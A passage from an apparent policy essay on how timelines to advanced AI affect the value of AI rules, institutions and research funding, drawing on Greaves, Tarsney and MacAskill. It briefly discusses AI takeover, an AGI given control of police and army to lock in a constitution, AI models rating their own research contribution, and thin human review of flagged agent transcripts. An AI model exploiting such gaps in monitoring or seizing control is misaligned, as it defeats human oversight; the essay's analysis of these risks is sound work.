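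Assuming a constant yearly risk is probably too pessimistic over long periods, because Freitas-Groff found that policies that survive their first few decades tend to stay. If the risk were 10 per cent for five years and 2 per cent after that, the rule would have a 0.45 chance of lasting nineteen years. The rule would still be more likely to matter if AI arrived early.

A rule also stops making a difference once another legislature or a later government would have passed it anyway. This might happen if society would respond to AI's dangers regardless, as Barnett expects. Suppose this, like repeal, has a 10 per cent chance of happening each year. The chance that the original rule still makes a difference is then 0.66 after two years and less than 0.02 after nineteen.

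The second part of the model, whether the measure binds the right developers, also depends on the date. Today's leading companies will probably still lead in 2028, so a law that covers Anthropic, OpenAI and Google would probably cover the right developers. By 2045, the leaders may be companies that don't yet exist. For a banking rule, the problem is an early arrival, which leaves little time for anyone to copy the rule into a law on frontier AI.

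Early arrival could also make repeal more likely. Jedlička argues in *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) that the mere expectation of very advanced AI may cause major social conflict, which could redirect or reverse its development. Jedlička compares this to a bank run, in which customers' belief that a bank will fail makes it fail. If political turmoil raised the risk of repeal to 50 per cent in the second year, the rule's chance of surviving both years would fall from 0.81 to 0.45. The 50 per cent figure is a guess, because Jedlička uses historical analogies and does not estimate how likely such turmoil is.

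### Measures that are ready and measures that are slow

Suppose a government begins building a testing institute that will take four years to become useful, and that the institute then faces the same 10 per cent yearly risk of closure. It would compare with an existing rule as follows:

| Chance of being in place | AI arrives in 2 years | AI arrives in 19 years |
|---|---|---|
| Rule already in force | 0.81 | 0.14 |
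| Institute that takes four years to build | 0 | 0.21 |

Someone who thought the two dates equally likely would give the rule a 0.47 chance of being in place when it was needed, and the institute a 0.10 chance. These figures slightly understate the case for the institute, because a half-built one could still do some testing. They also leave out the size of the effect, and a good institute might do many times as much good as a weak disclosure rule.

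If advanced AI arrives early, rules that already apply to frontier developers, such as California's SB 53 and the EU's duties on general-purpose models, matter more as precedents than rules that take effect later. The EU's main rules on high-risk uses start in December 2027, by which time the AI Futures Project expects superhuman AI researchers to exist. Even if Congress passed the draft SAFE AI Act in January 2027, most of it would not apply until mid-2028.

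Influence through institutions depends even more on an early start. Moës thought "a couple of years is really way too short" to build contacts, understand the issues and influence policy. If advanced AI arrives in 2028, governments will have to rely on safety specialists who are already involved.

These dates also depend on what governments do. Lifland and colleagues assume no substantial deliberate slowdown, but they want one, ideally a pause across the industry followed by an international agreement. If governments delayed the arrival of advanced AI from two years from now to four, the institute in the example would open in time, but the existing rule's chance of surviving until then would fall from 0.81 to 0.66. A slowdown therefore makes slow measures more useful, and anyone who expects one has more reason to start building institutions now.

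### Whether AI can shorten research lags

Funding is the slowest channel. The Alignment Project took about seven months to choose its first projects, and training new people takes longer. A student who begins a four-year doctorate in autumn 2027 will finish in 2031. If AI arrives in 2028, new grants can help mainly by paying people who already know the field.

AI could shorten some of this work by doing it. Anthropic reports in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that Claude led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1 per cent in February. "Led" means that Claude could do most of a task from a general instruction while people supervised. Claude did none of the measured work entirely on its own.

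The Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026), in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作*, explains how Anthropic calculated this. The company drew about 15,000 tasks from internal work records, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into categories. Claude then investigated how staff did each kind of task, and a separate Claude model rated how much of the work AI had automated. Because Anthropic's models were rating their own contribution, the exact percentage is unreliable. The rise since February is more informative if the method stayed the same.

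Faster research does not necessarily let safety researchers finish more work before advanced AI arrives. Suppose advanced AI is four years away at the normal pace and safety researchers produce one unit of results a year, so they will have four units when it arrives. If AI doubles the speed of both safety and capability research, advanced AI arrives in two years, and safety researchers still have four units. A funder that takes seven months to choose projects would then use up 29 per cent of the available time instead of 15 per cent.

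Safety benefits only if AI speeds up safety research more than capability research. There is some reason to expect this. Capability research needs large amounts of computing power for training and experiments, so faster workers soon have to wait for computers. Safety research usually needs less computing power than training a frontier model, as Anthropic points out. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* roughly estimates that AI would have to make research staff about five times faster to double overall AI progress. Anthropic had implied a far higher figure. If a fivefold speedup of staff doubled the pace of capability research but tripled that of safety research, safety researchers in the example would have six units when advanced AI arrived.

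People would still have to check the results. Anthropic's monitoring of its own AI agents flags about 100,000 transcripts each week, but only the 50 or so most urgent reach human reviewers, 凤凰网 reports. Such limited human review would be dangerous in safety research, because a false but convincing result could persuade a developer to release an unsafe model. A funder who expects AI soon might therefore do better to fund access to strong models and experienced people to check the models' work than to fund new doctoral places.

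### Whether effects fade

In 2021, *Bridging the Gap* asked whether much larger trends would eventually outweigh the effects of near-term AI policy, and how much influence anyone could have if AI designs or politics changed greatly in the meantime. Philosophers have asked the same about actions in general. J. J. C. Smart suggested that an action's remote effects fade like the furthest ripples from a stone dropped in a pond.

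Hilary Greaves rejects this comparison. *Cluelessness* gives the example of stopping to help an old lady across the road. This slightly delays both of you and the people you meet afterwards. Some of them were going to conceive a child that day, and even a few seconds' delay will almost certainly mean a different child. Everything that child and their descendants do is then a consequence of your stopping. Such effects grow over time, and they don't reliably cancel out. If 10,000 independent effects each add or subtract one unit of good at random, the total will typically be tens of units away from zero.

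The effects of an AI law will probably not fade, but those who pass it want to know whether the effects they intended will last. Christian Tarsney's *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism* models this problem mathematically. Suppose an action moves the world into a better state. Each year, there is some chance of an event that would put the world in the same state whether or not anyone had acted, after which the action makes no difference. The calculation has the same form for a rule that might be repealed or that someone else would have passed anyway. Even if the chance of such an event is only 1 per cent a year, the chance that the action still makes a difference after a thousand years is about one in 23,000.

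Tarsney concludes that the far future could be so large that even a tiny chance of influencing it outweighs more certain benefits today, but that under some plausible assumptions this argument depends on minuscule probabilities of enormous payoffs. The case for present-day AI governance does not need to rely on such probabilities, because a rule that prevents a disaster in 2029 would be very valuable whatever happens in the far future.

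### How effects could become permanent

MacAskill's essay is a reply to the view that most effects "wash out". He accepts that history has been in constant flux but denies that this must continue. History could be like a roulette ball, which moves unpredictably while the wheel spins and then settles in one slot. Societies have kept changing partly because rulers die, cannot fully control what the next generation believes, and face rebellions, rivals and new inventions. Advanced AI could weaken all these causes of change.

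Suppose one government, or a group of allies, becomes far more powerful than everyone else and wants its constitution to last forever. It trains an AGI to understand and enforce the constitution, and gives the AGI control of the police and army. It keeps copies of the AGI in several places so that no accident can destroy it. Whenever the government builds a newer system, it loads the original AGI to check that the new one has the same goals. MacAskill compares this to asking the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton what the US Constitution means.

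Other routes include leaders who never age, parents or companies that choose the values of the beings they create, and people who alter their own minds so they can never doubt their beliefs. If defending territory became much easier than attacking it, whoever first settled other star systems might also keep them indefinitely.

A government sure of ten years in power could use them to secure twenty more, and those to secure another forty. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity". This idea is the strongest link between his essay and ordinary AI policy, because a rule that lasts only three years could have permanent effects if someone tries to seize power during those years. For example, a law requiring developers to report secret instructions in military AI might stop a coup and then be repealed without losing its main benefit.

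MacAskill estimates that the expected variance in the future's value will fall by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than human extinction or an AI takeover. Variance measures how widely the possible outcomes are spread. Suppose the future will be worth either 0 or 100, with equal chances. If events this century make either outcome about 79% likely, the variance falls by about a third, though the other outcome remains possible.

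This is a personal judgement, not a calculation. It is also about how much events will settle, not how much today's policymakers can influence them. A few company executives or generals might make most of the decisive choices in 2035 without knowing about current laws such as SB 53. Permanent control may also be harder to achieve than MacAskill expects. A reader of his summary, Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, asked what would happen if several immortal institutions with conflicting values kept competing. Such rivals might stay in balance if defence is easy, but otherwise things could keep changing.

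### Whether anyone can know the direction

If a policy's effects are bad, it is worse for them to be permanent than temporary. Greaves distinguishes two kinds of ignorance about whether an action's long-term effects will be good or bad. Helping an old lady might lead to the birth of a dictator a century later, but so might walking past her, and there is no reason to think one more likely than the other. The two possibilities therefore cancel out when we estimate which action is better. Greaves calls this simple cluelessness and considers it harmless.

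In complex cluelessness, there are real reasons to expect an action to have good long-term effects and others to expect bad ones, but no clear way to weigh them. Greaves's example is a charity that gives out bednets to prevent malaria. The nets save children's lives, which also affects the size of the population. People can argue seriously that a larger population would be good or bad for everyone else, and that effect might be bigger than the benefit to the children. Treating both possibilities as equally likely would be arbitrary, because the arguments on each side are of different kinds. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* (2019), a reply to Greaves, argues that her distinction between simple and complex cluelessness fails and that the problem is worse than she believes.

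AI policy usually involves the complex kind. Hassabis, for example, said that "wrong regulation is worse than no regulation" and argued against writing rules before people understand the technology better. He also reportedly warned of a serious security incident within about two years unless governments and companies raise safety standards. Both warnings are reasonable, and a legislator who accepts both still has to decide which danger is greater.

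This doubt applies to inaction too, since leaving AI unregulated also has long-term effects that nobody can foresee. MacAskill adds that it applies to some of the goals that look safest, such as preventing AI from disempowering or killing humanity. After such a takeover, AI would probably build a civilisation of its own. Anyone who wants to prevent a takeover for the sake of the far future is already judging that civilisation to be worse than a human one, and so cannot claim to know nothing about which futures are better.

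### Testing one measure

Suppose a law required frontier developers to publish full outside assessments of how much AI speeds up their research. Publication could warn governments that advanced AI was close and give them time to prepare, but it could also help competitors. Anthropic said its redactions to METR's report were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

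Suppose two advisers agree that a month of extra preparation makes up for competitors moving a month faster. The first sees a 30 per cent chance that publication will make governments prepare six months earlier, an expected gain of 1.8 months. She also sees a 20 per cent chance that it will speed competitors up by three months, an expected loss of 0.6, so she expects a net gain of 1.2 months from the law. The second puts the chances at 10 and 40 per cent, so he expects a gain of 0.6 months and a loss of 1.2, for a net loss of 0.6.

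Greaves suggests that if the evidence supports both advisers equally well, a rational legislator might have to keep both sets of estimates in mind instead of choosing one. Each decision is then better on one set and worse on the other. A permissive rule would allow either decision, while a strict rule would allow neither and so be no use to a legislature that has to vote.

The legislature would do better to find out which adviser is right. It could ask independent engineers, bound to secrecy, how many months the unpublished evidence would save a competitor. A figure for the pace of research might save none, while details of a training method might save many. The legislature should also ask security agencies what rivals already know. Lifland and colleagues think China could probably steal the training recipe for a superhuman AI researcher, and perhaps the model itself. If so, keeping the evidence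 from the public would slow China less than it seems, though publication could still help other companies.

The legislature would also need to know what governments do with such warnings. METR's report led the AI Futures Project to change its forecasts within five days, but a new forecast protects hospitals only if someone acts on it. Officials' records could show whether the report led them to bring forward any security work or testing, and whether it led them to spend more on developing AI faster. If it did lead to more such spending, the first adviser's six months of preparation might actually be spent speeding up development.

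A change to the law could make the answer matter less. METR published its main conclusions and was free to say that Anthropic had removed evidence and whether the findings depended on that evidence. A law could require the same, and also require that the full evidence go to a government testing institute in confidence. If this halved the harm from helping competitors but kept five sixths of the benefit, the first adviser would expect a gain of 1.2 months, as before, and the second adviser's expected loss would shrink from 0.6 months to 0.1. They would still disagree about whether to pass the law.
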